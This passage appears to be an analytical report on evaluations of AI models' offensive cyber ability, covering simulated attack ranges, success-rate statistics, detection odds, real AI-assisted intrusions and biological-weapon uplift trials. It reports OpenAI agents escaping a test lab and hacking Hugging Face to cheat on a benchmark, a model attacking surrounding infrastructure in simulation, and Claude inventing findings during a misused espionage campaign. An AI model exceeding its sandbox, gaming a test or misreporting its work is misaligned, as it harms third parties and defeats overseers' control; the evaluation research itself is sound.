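Meyerson and colleagues divided the puzzle into steps themselves, and they acknowledge that a short program could solve it. Their result shows that models can keep executing a correct plan almost indefinitely once somebody has divided it into small steps, but not that a model could produce such a plan for a task it had never seen.

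### Loud mistakes and silent ones

These experiments give little support to the idea that models fail at a constant rate per step. The rate varies enormously between models, rises during a run for some and stays level for others, and falls when the software around the model changes. The closest match to a constant rate came from models doing arithmetic in a single output, with no signal when they had made a mistake. None of these controlled studies includes a model as recent as Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra, so they are better evidence of how errors behave than of how often current models make them.

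Feedback makes a large difference because it exposes mistakes that would otherwise stay hidden. A wrong password fails at once, and the model can try another. This is better than voting because one correct guess is enough, even if most are wrong. But the model still has to notice the feedback. About a third of Claude Sonnet 4's failures in HORIZON were classed as "environment" failures, a category that includes continuing as though a failed command had worked.

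Other mistakes in an attack produce no signal. A model may overlook a machine in a long scan, copy a username wrongly into its notes or decide too early that a route is closed. Suppose it gets each of 32 steps right on the first try 90% of the time. On 28 of them it notices its failures and repairs nine in ten, but it gets no feedback on the other four. It would finish about half its attempts, compared with 72% if it had feedback on every step and 3% if it had none. The four steps without feedback would cause more of the failures than the other 28 combined.

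## What the simulated networks show

In the controlled experiments, researchers could make a task longer without making its steps much harder, but the tasks were harmless and the models are now old. AISI's cyber ranges test the newest models on whole attacks, but AISI can't lengthen an attack without also changing what the attacker has to do.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network). AISI planted weaknesses that form a route through the network, and the 32 steps are checkpoints along it, from a first survey to a complete takeover. The trade publication TechInformed, reporting on joint tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, notes that the steps are "not equal units of work". The later steps require longer sequences of actions and more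 specialist knowledge.

Cooling Tower has only seven steps. It simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment in a plant, but parts of the network are ordinary office IT.

### From half the chain to all of it

Until April 2026, no publicly released model had finished The Last Ones. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of them, completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did not finish in any of ten full attempts. Claude Mythos Preview then averaged 22 steps and finished three attempts.

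A month later, AISI reported that a later version of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. AISI noted that ability can jump like this between versions of one model, without a new release.

GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts by AISI's count in May. The news site gentic.news, covering AISI's first report on the model, gave two of ten. The site also gave scores on expert-level puzzles of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which had similar puzzle scores, did about equally well on the range, while GPT-5.4, which scored clearly lower, never finished it. Puzzle scores were therefore a rough guide to which models could complete the chain.

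In the later joint tests that TechInformed describes, the leading American models, with their safeguards off, completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. By then, four closed models had finished the whole range, and the two best had done so in six and seven of ten attempts. The range had therefore become too easy to measure much further progress.

### What three in ten implies about each step

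If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, the first version of Mythos Preview succeeded at each step 96.3% of the time. The newer version, which finished 60% of its attempts, succeeded at each step 98.4% of the time (0.6^(1/32)). On these assumptions, it doubled the completion rate by cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6%.

The same assumptions predict that the first version would complete 18 steps on average, but it completed 22. The mismatch is larger among the seven failed attempts, which ended after about 18 steps on average, compared with the formula's prediction of about 12.

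The calculation can also start from each model's average progress. The table below gives the constant step success rate that would produce that average, and the number of finished attempts that rate predicts. The table includes Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from the joint tests.

| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Step success rate that gives this average | Finishes predicted in ten attempts | Finishes observed |
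|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 2.2 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 95.8% | 2.5 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 97.6% | 4.6 | 3 |

Luck could explain any one of these rows. For example, a model with a 46% chance of finishing would complete three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time. But all three models finished less often than their average progress predicts, as they would if the later steps were harder. A model that passed each of the first 16 steps 98.5% of the time and each of the last 16 steps 94.2% of the time would finish 30% of its attempts and average 22 steps, as Mythos Preview did. Average progress on this range probably made models look closer to finishing than they were, because the remaining steps were the hardest.

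A token limit could produce the same pattern. Models usually run out of tokens late in the chain, so those failures would raise the average number of steps completed without adding any finished attempts.

### How little ten attempts can show

The first version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true completion rate between 7% and 65%. The newer version succeeded in six of ten, which is compatible with 26% to 88%. The corresponding step success rates are 91.9% to 98.7% for the first version and 95.9% to 99.6% for the newer one, so the ranges overlap heavily.

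Between them, the two versions finished nine of twenty attempts. If they were equally good, chance alone would give the newer version six or more of those nine successes about 18% of the time. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%. With only ten attempts, even the discrepancy over GPT-5.5 changes the implied step success rate, from 95.1% for two successes to 96.3% for three.

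More attempts would make these numbers more precise, but they would still come from a single network. How well a model happens to know that network's software will help or hurt it in every attempt. An evaluator needs more networks to find out how typical a result is, and AISI had two in May.

### What a larger token budget does

AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, or about 3.1 million per step, which is more than its time-horizon tests allow for a whole puzzle. Even this limit may have ended some attempts too early. The average number of steps Mythos Preview completed was still rising at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected the model to get further with more.

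An invented example shows why the slope of that line matters. One model never makes a fatal mistake but uses 4 million tokens per step, so with 100 million tokens it always stops after 25 steps, before the task is finished. A second model uses fewer tokens per step but cannot do step 26. An evaluator who recorded only where the attempts ended would see each model fail ten times after step 25, and might conclude that both had met a bottleneck step. On AISI's kind of chart, the first model's line would still be climbing when the tokens ran out, while the second model's line would already be flat. With 130 million tokens, the first model would finish every time and the second would still fail at step 26.

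Mythos Preview's line resembles the first model's more than the second's, which suggests that the token budget caused at least some of its seven failures. But the line is an average, which can keep rising when only a few attempts are still advancing, so it doesn't show that all seven would have finished with more tokens.

AISI found that recent models gain the most from larger token budgets, but it made fewer long runs with older models. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex, it made 15 attempts with up to 10 million tokens but only five with up to 100 million. It stopped GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 10 million, so how they would have performed with 100 million is unknown.

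An attacker's token limit depends mostly on money. AISI paid roughly $85 for a full attempt with Claude Opus 4.6, so an attempt with twice the token budget would cost about $170 at the same price per token. An attacker could therefore cheaply overcome any failure caused only by AISI's limit, provided the model kept making progress and the price per token didn't rise.

### Where attempts stalled

Some models did stop making progress well before they ran out of tokens, most clearly GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11. Its result led AISI to warn that trajectories alone do not show whether a model lacked a skill or could not sustain a long plan. Averages also do not show how individual attempts ended. An average that levels off at step 11 could mean that every attempt stopped there, or that half stopped at step 5 and half at step 17. Only the first would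 point to a bottleneck at step 11.

The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of Cooling Tower, so its failure didn't show how well it could attack industrial equipment. The newer version finished three times, so it could do the industrial steps at least some of the time. It also got past the obstacle in the IT sections without anyone supplying the missing step.

The results on the two ranges also show that the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty. Three successes in ten attempts on Cooling Tower's seven steps imply a step success rate of 84%, while the same model version's six in ten on The Last Ones imply 98.4%. If the steps in both ranges had been equally hard, the model would have finished Cooling Tower 89% of the time. This difference is too large to be explained by the small number of attempts. Even at the lowest plausible step success rate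 for The Last Ones, the model would have finished Cooling Tower about 75% of the time, and three or fewer successes would occur in only about one of every 300 sets of ten attempts.

Cooling Tower, with seven steps, was therefore harder for this model than The Last Ones, with 32. This is evidence against the idea that models fail because a task has many steps, and is consistent with a few hard steps mattering more. It is weaker evidence about whether tasks that take longer to complete are harder for models, because a step in Cooling Tower may take an expert much longer than a step in The Last Ones.

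### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a range without the planted weaknesses of the first two. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

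The network has three separately administered parts, for the company's general business, its IT management and its research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and automated software that watches individual machines for malicious activity. AISI told the models only their goal, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part. They started on a machine that could reach the network, with no login details for it and no internet access.

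AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it used a version that OpenAI had not yet released and ran the tests between 10 and 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
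| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's success rate would still be 92% if its interrupted twelfth run were counted as a failure. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Luck is a much less likely explanation for these results than for three or six successes in ten. A model with a true completion rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve attempts only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate on this network is probably higher than that. AISI had not planned a route, so there was no fixed list of steps from which to calculate a step success rate, as there was on The Last Ones. If the route had 32 equally hard steps, a model would need to pass each one 99.2% of the time to complete the whole route 78% of the time.

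The two Astra models differed only in speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over a third of its predecessor's time and cost about 60% less, $168 compared with $429. Completion rates can't show further improvement once a model finishes every time, but an attacker would still notice the lower price.

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X that the institute had thought the range would "hold for a lot longer". Some press coverage contrasted the five months AISI spent building the range with the five hours the fastest run took. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this doesn't compare human attackers with AI ones. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say precisely by how much.

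### What the Astra models did differently

According to AISI's technical report, the Astra models treated the network as a research problem. They "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" (quoted in Zorz) and combined what they learned on different systems. They also built their own tools and repaired broken ones. AISI had never seen a model behave like this on one of its ranges.

The earlier ranges may not have required such research. On a network with planted weaknesses, a model can make a lot of progress by recognising known flaws and applying known methods. The absence of such research in AISI's earlier tests is therefore weak evidence that older models couldn't do it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is better evidence, because that model was tested on the same network as the Astra models.

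A model that designs experiments to test its own guesses can also keep errors from building up, because it gets feedback the network doesn't otherwise give and can drop a wrong idea before building on it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, even though its median run lasted almost two days, long enough for many wrong guesses. That would be unlikely if most of its mistakes had gone uncorrected.

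The Astra models did not need an unusually large token budget, and they evidently used their tokens better than earlier models had. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about a quarter less than the 100 million AISI allows for a single attempt on The Last Ones, an easier network. The first version of Mythos Preview had failed there seven times out of ten with that allowance.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol failed

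GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on Irregular's single-skill challenges show that it was a capable model. OpenAI released it in July 2026 and rated its hacking ability "High", one level below "Critical". AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra about four months later.

Steady growth in time horizons would not produce a jump from no completed attempts to twelve out of twelve in four months. If horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow by about 80% in that time. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra's true completion rate was only 78% and its horizon was 1.8 times as long as Sol's. At a constant failure rate per hour, Sol would have completed about 64% of its attempts (0.78^1.8), and would have had a less than 1% chance of failing five times in a row. For Sol to complete as few as one attempt in ten, GPT-6.2 Astra's horizon would have to be about nine times as long as Sol's, which would take about 15 months of growth at the same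 pace.

Progress may have been that fast. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already beaten the trend, and Thesis9 reports that AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and saw no sign of a slowdown. But a missing skill explains the jump more simply. If Zero Energy can be beaten only by working out new methods, models would fail every time until they learned to do this, however reliable they were at everything else, and could then succeed every time. AISI's observation that the Astra models did original research fits this explanation.

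AISI says that Sol might simply have needed more time, more tokens or different prompting to succeed. If so, Sol had the skill but was too slow or too poorly directed to use it within the limits of the test. Running Sol again with either a larger budget or the Astra models' key findings would help to settle whether it lacked the skill.

Either way, OpenAI overcame the barrier within months. Sol's successors had whatever it had lacked, and nobody had to supply the difficult steps for them. This supports the view that the gap is temporary, but it also shows that a bottleneck can make it close suddenly. Because Sol failed every time, an evaluator would have seen no rise in the completion rate before a later model succeeded every time.

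### The setup error and other limits

A misconfigured router in the range gave the models an unintended advantage by letting them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. They still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started in the position of an intruder who already had a foothold. The results therefore do not show that the models could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

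The error changes how much of a full attack the 23 successful runs covered. It cannot explain why the Astra models succeeded and Sol did not, because all three attempted the same range. It also matters less for the comparison with The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, where the attacker starts inside the network by design.

Zero Energy also had no security team watching the network. Automated software protected the machines, but no person or AI system responded to alarms, so detection never ended an attempt early the way it might at a company with a good security team.

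Zorz lists several other ways in which the range was easier or narrower than a real target. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well on the virtual machines AISI used. The software had no security updates from September 2026 or later. The network was small and had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that most organisations accumulate. Some of these differences could instead help a defender, since a small network without forgotten systems offers fewer ways in.

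AISI regards the results as a lower bound, since a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the model might produce stronger ones. It did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The Astra models already finished the attack in every completed run, so such improvements could only make their attacks on this range faster or cheaper. The improvements could matter more on a harder range, or for a model like Sol.

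The findings also depend on what evaluators mean by "hardened". AISI says its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models under the criterion for new attacks on hardened targets. A model can also reach that rating by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. Zero Energy does not test this ability. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on its own scenarios and judged that the model could pose meaningful risks to real systems, but found that it did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". The two evaluators built different targets, so both findings can be right. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on Zero Energy and would very likely succeed there again, but those runs tested it on only one network.

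## Whether success in simulation carries over to real networks

A sceptic can accept all the Zero Energy results and still doubt that the Astra models could attack a real company from start to finish. The models only had to recover the password data of one administrator account, on a network where nobody was trying to stop them. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, AISI itself says the results do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm on a live network. The sceptic concludes that a range tests only the middle of an attack.

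### What a range leaves out

A real intruder first has to get into the network, but on AISI's ranges the attacker starts inside, or effectively did on Zero Energy because of the router error. A model that always succeeded once inside but got in only one time in five would complete the whole attack one time in five. Intruders often get in by deceiving an employee, which a simulated company without real users cannot test.

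Real networks also contain far more systems than simulated ones that have nothing to do with the attacker's goal. Suppose a model tries leads in random order and spends an hour on each. It needs about 10 hours on average to find the one good lead among 20, and about 100 hours if there are 200. But a large organisation's forgotten machines may also be good leads. If ten of the 200 leads work, the model finds the first in about 18 hours on average. A larger network therefore isn't necessarily harder to attack.

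A model that is good at attacking one kind of network may be worse at attacking another. AISI, quoted by Zorz, notes that most organisations rely on cloud services to manage logins and security, so a company that runs everything on its own premises, as in Zero Energy, is unusual today.

A test on a range ends when the model gains control, but a criminal or spy wants control for a further purpose. A thief has to find and remove the valuable data, an extortionist has to get paid, and a spy may need to stay hidden for months. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours, which provides little evidence about whether it could keep its access for months.

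### How detection changes the odds

A mistake that a model could retry on an undefended range may end the attempt on a monitored network. Suppose each try at a step succeeds with probability p, and defenders notice a failed try and stop the attack with probability d. If they don't notice, the model tries again, for as long as it needs. Its chance of getting past the step is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If d is 0, this equals 1, so the model always gets through in the end. If d is 1, it equals p, and the chance of finishing n steps is p^n, as in the argument that length itself defeats models. For a chain of 32 steps, the formula gives:

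| Chance that defenders catch a failed try | Finishes, if 90% of tries succeed | Finishes, if 50% of tries succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 97% | 73% |
| 10% | 70% | 5% |
| 50% | 18% | 1 in 430,000 |
| 100% | 3% | 1 in 4.3 billion |

An evaluator using an undefended range could distinguish these two models only by their cost. Over the whole chain, the first makes fewer than four failed tries on average and the second makes 32. The completion rate doesn't show how often a model failed before succeeding or how visible those failures were, and an evaluator needs to know both to predict how the model would do against defenders.

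Defenders can also notice an intruder who makes no mistakes, and a longer attack gives them more time to do so. Suppose a security team finds and removes intruders at a constant rate, catching half of them within 24 hours. A run as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median would then finish undisturbed 64% of the time, compared with 29% for a run as long as GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours. The difference in speed, which changed only the cost on Zero Energy, would more than double the success rate against this team.

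Irregular's evasion challenges test the relevant skill more directly, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on them. If an attack required three separate acts of evasion and each had a 52% chance of success, the model would have a 14% chance of getting through all three, however good it was at everything else. But the average could also mean that the model always beats about half of the defences tested and never beats the others. In that case, the outcome would depend mostly on which defences a company had bought.

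Detection protects a particular company better than it protects companies in general, because a criminal who wants money from anyone can attack many companies, while a spy who wants one ministry's files can't switch targets. An attacker with a 3% chance against each of 100 companies has a 95% chance of breaking into at least one, if the outcomes are independent. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, all 100 attempts would cost $16,800.

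### A real system with working alarms

In a two-week exercise, AISI tested models on a staging deployment of its own research platform, a separate copy used for testing changes. The copy had the same defences as the platform that researchers use, and its alarms were on, but it held no real data. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the exercise, which produced the unintuitive five-step route mentioned earlier.

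The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access to a virtual machine, so the exercise, like the ranges, skipped the break-in. The goal was to reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. AISI's staff tried three methods: having a model review the source code, letting an agent explore the system by itself, and having a security researcher direct a model and approve each action.

The agent working alone and the model with a human partner both found the five-step route, so no person was needed to join the steps, although AISI's engineers had to build the test first. The whole project cost less than £1,000 in tokens, including the £150 or less that one model used to find the route. The platform in daily use had the same flaw, which AISI has since fixed.

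Reviewing the source code produced the most warnings marked "high" or "critical", but many of the problems were minor or impossible to exploit. Experienced engineers had to sort through them, so this method took the most human time even though it was easy to start. An attacker's agent could sort such leads by testing them on the live system, but each failed test could set off an alarm.

AISI ran two alarm systems. A basic commercial product flagged none of the agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced one correctly flagged some of the aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to assume credentials. In the formula, d was close to zero for the first product and clearly higher for the second. A company with only the basic product would have been little better protected than an undefended range. The exercise did not test whether a security team would have acted on the alarms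 in time.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes a campaign against real targets. Anthropic detected it that September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators misled Claude about the purpose of the work and used it against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. They succeeded in a small number of cases.

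Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. The operators chose the targets and approved the move from surveying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to go further, and the choice of data to take.

Claude's 80% to 90% share of the work does not show how far it could have got alone. The operators may have kept those decisions because Claude made them badly, in which case the attack depended on them. Or they may have wanted control over a sensitive operation even though Claude could have made the decisions well. An attack without people would go much worse in the first case than in the second.

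Claude did need its operators to check its results. Anthropic reported that the model often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A false password is easy to catch by trying it, but correcting a false claim that a stolen file is important takes more judgement.

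Security researchers soon criticised the account. Kevin Beaumont objected that it included no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations recognise the same attack, and that existing defences should already detect the open-source tools involved. Anthropic also had to correct a statement that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The corrected version says thousands of requests, often several per second.

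Anthropic estimated how much the AI did from its own reading of its records, which outsiders could not check. Those records cover what the operators asked Claude to do, so any work the operators did elsewhere would be missing, and the AI's share would look too large. The campaign is good evidence that a model can do most of the labour in a real intrusion, but much weaker evidence that it could have completed one by itself.

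### More attacks, but familiar ones

A year later, such attacks had become much more common. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described them in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on 24 November 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen a marked rise since September in attacks using "agentic offensive frameworks". These are agent scaffolds that developers built for authorised security testing, but attackers now run them on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones.

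The NCSC found that the weaknesses the agents exploited were not new, and said their tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

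This pattern is to be expected when there are many targets. Attackers who can try every exposed system with little effort can get into some of them using known methods, even with a low success rate, as long as enough organisations have left a known weakness open.

The agents were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future frameworks might be stealthier. For now, a company that monitors its network has a good chance of noticing these attacks, but results from the ranges don't account for this.

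It is less clear how much of each attack the agents completed alone. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold for further "agent- or human-driven activity". In the second group, the agent had completed the break-in, a step AISI's ranges omit, but either a person or an agent could have done the rest. The findings are therefore consistent with agents acting alone in some attacks and people linking the steps in others, but they do not establish how common either was.

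The NCSC's findings are also limited evidence about the best models, because they mostly describe what people can do with cheaper ones, although some attackers had resold access to commercial models. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, those available between September and November roughly matched the leading models of February to July. The Astra models came later.

An accident in the summer of 2026 provides clearer evidence of autonomy. OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without a human attacker choosing the target or linking the steps. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem* (Kervin, 2026) reports that they escaped a test lab and hacked the company to cheat on the benchmark.

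OpenAI later built a simulation of the incident to see which models would try something similar. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. These figures measure how often the models tried, not whether they could have succeeded. The original incident shows that agents can carry out a complete intrusion into a real company's systems without being asked, though a company hit by accident may be easier to breach than one an attacker has picked for its value.

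In *Stop saying AI hacked the system*, Caruana (2026) objects to describing such cases as AI hacking. He discusses the Hugging Face incident together with agents that got into a gym's booking system and reached non-public information at Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. He argues that AI is speeding up attacks by finding weaknesses that already exist. This is a fair objection to the claim that AI has invented new kinds of attack, but a weaker one to the claim that models can complete a whole attack, because human intruders mostly use existing weaknesses too.

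### What OpenAI's "Critical" rating means

OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to be its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The company said in August 2026 that preliminary test results were too strong to rule that level out, and it confirmed the rating on 1 September.

A model earns the rating if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real systems or carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish. It could do the first without being able to run a whole campaign against a company.

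OpenAI's short explanation of the rating closely follows the first condition. OpenAI says that Astra, given suitable tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without step-by-step human guidance. Much of the published evidence concerns this ability.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit 41 known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some answers. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

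OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on a widely used browser and an operating system, both hardened against attack. A human researcher working with an agent usually suggests ideas, points it to a promising part of the program and keeps it out of dead ends. In these tests, the experts supervised for safety and checked results but were not allowed to contribute ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, internet access and up to 64 subagents, which are additional copies of a model that work on parts of the task.

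Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

These were full chains, since the model had to find flaws and use each result in the next step without help. But each chain stayed within one product on one machine. An attack on a company also requires deciding which machines matter and avoiding detection, and neither test measured those abilities.

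Irregular's results cover both single targets and longer attacks:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber: real software and devices, no planted flaw | 34 of 226 solved | 86 of 226 solved |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks, average success | 27% | 59% |
| CyScenarioBench: scenarios solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

CyScenarioBench, which tests planning, adaptation and recovery from failures, provided the most direct evidence about whole attacks when OpenAI made its decision. Astra had perfect scores on single-skill challenges in network attack and exploitation, but its average on the full scenarios was 41 points lower. Sol's average on the full scenarios had been 67 points below its network attack score and 58 points below its exploitation score.

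Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets and found that Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. One of Astra's successes, against a browser component, was in a test with the browser's sandbox switched off. The sandbox is a barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. In OpenAI's own test, Astra's attack did get past the sandbox. The source code, the subagents, the long running time and the choice of targets may explain some of the difference.

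The strongest evidence for the second condition came three months after the September rating, when AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over Zero Energy in every completed run. Constantin reports that OpenAI had by then given Astra the same rating. The September decision was therefore reasonable on the first condition, but the evidence on whole attacks was still mixed at the time.

### How the NCSC read the December results

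The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results the day AISI published them, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies quotes the agency as calling the results "a significant step up in cyber capability", but not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

The agency was more worried about weaker networks and thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet the government's security standards. AISI had built Zero Energy to follow many of the practices that such companies neglect.

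The NCSC expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027. It told organisations that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. It also asked them to take unnecessary systems off the internet and install security updates on the rest within hours instead of days.

It also expects attacks by the latest models to be detectable, as the autumn attacks were. Detection helps only if someone responds before the attack is finished. According to Martin, David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, has warned that automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. The response therefore still depends largely on people. An attack that began at midnight and was as quick as GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy would be over before six in the morning.

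## Biological agents, money and computing power: acquisition pathways

An AI agent attacking a network usually gets feedback within seconds on whether a command worked, so it can correct many of its mistakes easily. Feedback is slower in biological work, where a culture may take days to grow and the only sign of an early mistake may be that the procedure fails at the end.

Suppose a procedure has ten steps and each try at a step works half the time. If a try takes a minute and its result is obvious at once, the procedure takes 20 minutes on average. If a try takes a week, it takes 20 weeks. If nobody can tell whether any step worked until all ten are done, the same 50% success rate per step means that only about one run in 1,000 succeeds, and each run takes ten weeks.

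A person also has to do the laboratory work, and may lack practical skills that are hard to learn from written instructions. Evaluators therefore rarely test whether someone can complete a biological pathway from start to finish. Instead, they grade plans or measure uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than without it.

### How evaluators divide the pathway

Most tests cover one stage of the pathway. Knowledge tests consist of questions that a working specialist might face. In agentic design tasks, the model is given software tools and must produce a finished design or analysis. Protocol trials require written laboratory instructions complete enough for someone to follow. In red teaming, experts work with the model on a harmful scenario from the first idea to the final use, then rate the model's help and the resulting plan. Red teaming comes closest to covering the whole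 pathway, but nobody carries out the plan.

Anthropic judges the results against two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 (for "chemical and biological") if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use a known weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons. In April 2026, a model reached it if it could significantly help, for example, an expert-backed team with moderate resources. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview conceded that, read literally, this wording already applied to many models. By September Anthropic had changed it, and a model now reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. The newer wording is close to a test of a bottleneck step, because it depends on whether the model can supply the expertise whose absence currently stops such a team.

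Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, describes an influential early trial that tested only planning. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic decided that it could not rule out a serious increase in risk, so it released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, and kept the weaker Sonnet 4 at Level 2. The average score was enough for a decision about precautions, but a plan that scores 63% may still be useless because it may lack something that everything else depends on.

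### High scores and protocols that would fail

Mythos Preview's results on the two kinds of test looked very different. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version, without the usual safeguards, for the trials with people, and reported the highest score from any version of the model for the automated tests.

On two long-form virology tasks, in which an agent designs a complex acquisition process from start to finish, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 0.79 and 0.91. Anthropic treats scores above 0.80 as notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Mythos Preview scored 0.574, while human experts averaged 0.221.

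In the protocol trial, biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a published but difficult virology procedure. Graders marked each protocol out of 96 points and checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocols | Number of protocols | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
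|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview agents alone | 5 | 4.0 |

No participant produced a complete protocol. The best protocols written with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures. Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider an average below 1.8 critical failures notable. The group using Opus 4.5 did better than the group using the newer Opus 4.6, perhaps because it could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, though chance could easily explain a difference between groups of ten.

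The agents working alone did about as well as the biologists who used the same model. The biologists evidently couldn't correct the steps the model got wrong, probably because they knew too little about this procedure to spot the errors.

A protocol that avoids 17 of the 18 critical failures passes 94% of the checks, which matches Mythos Preview's higher score on the long-form tasks, but it still fails every time. Each step depends on the ones before it, so excellent instructions elsewhere can't make up for a step that ruins the material.

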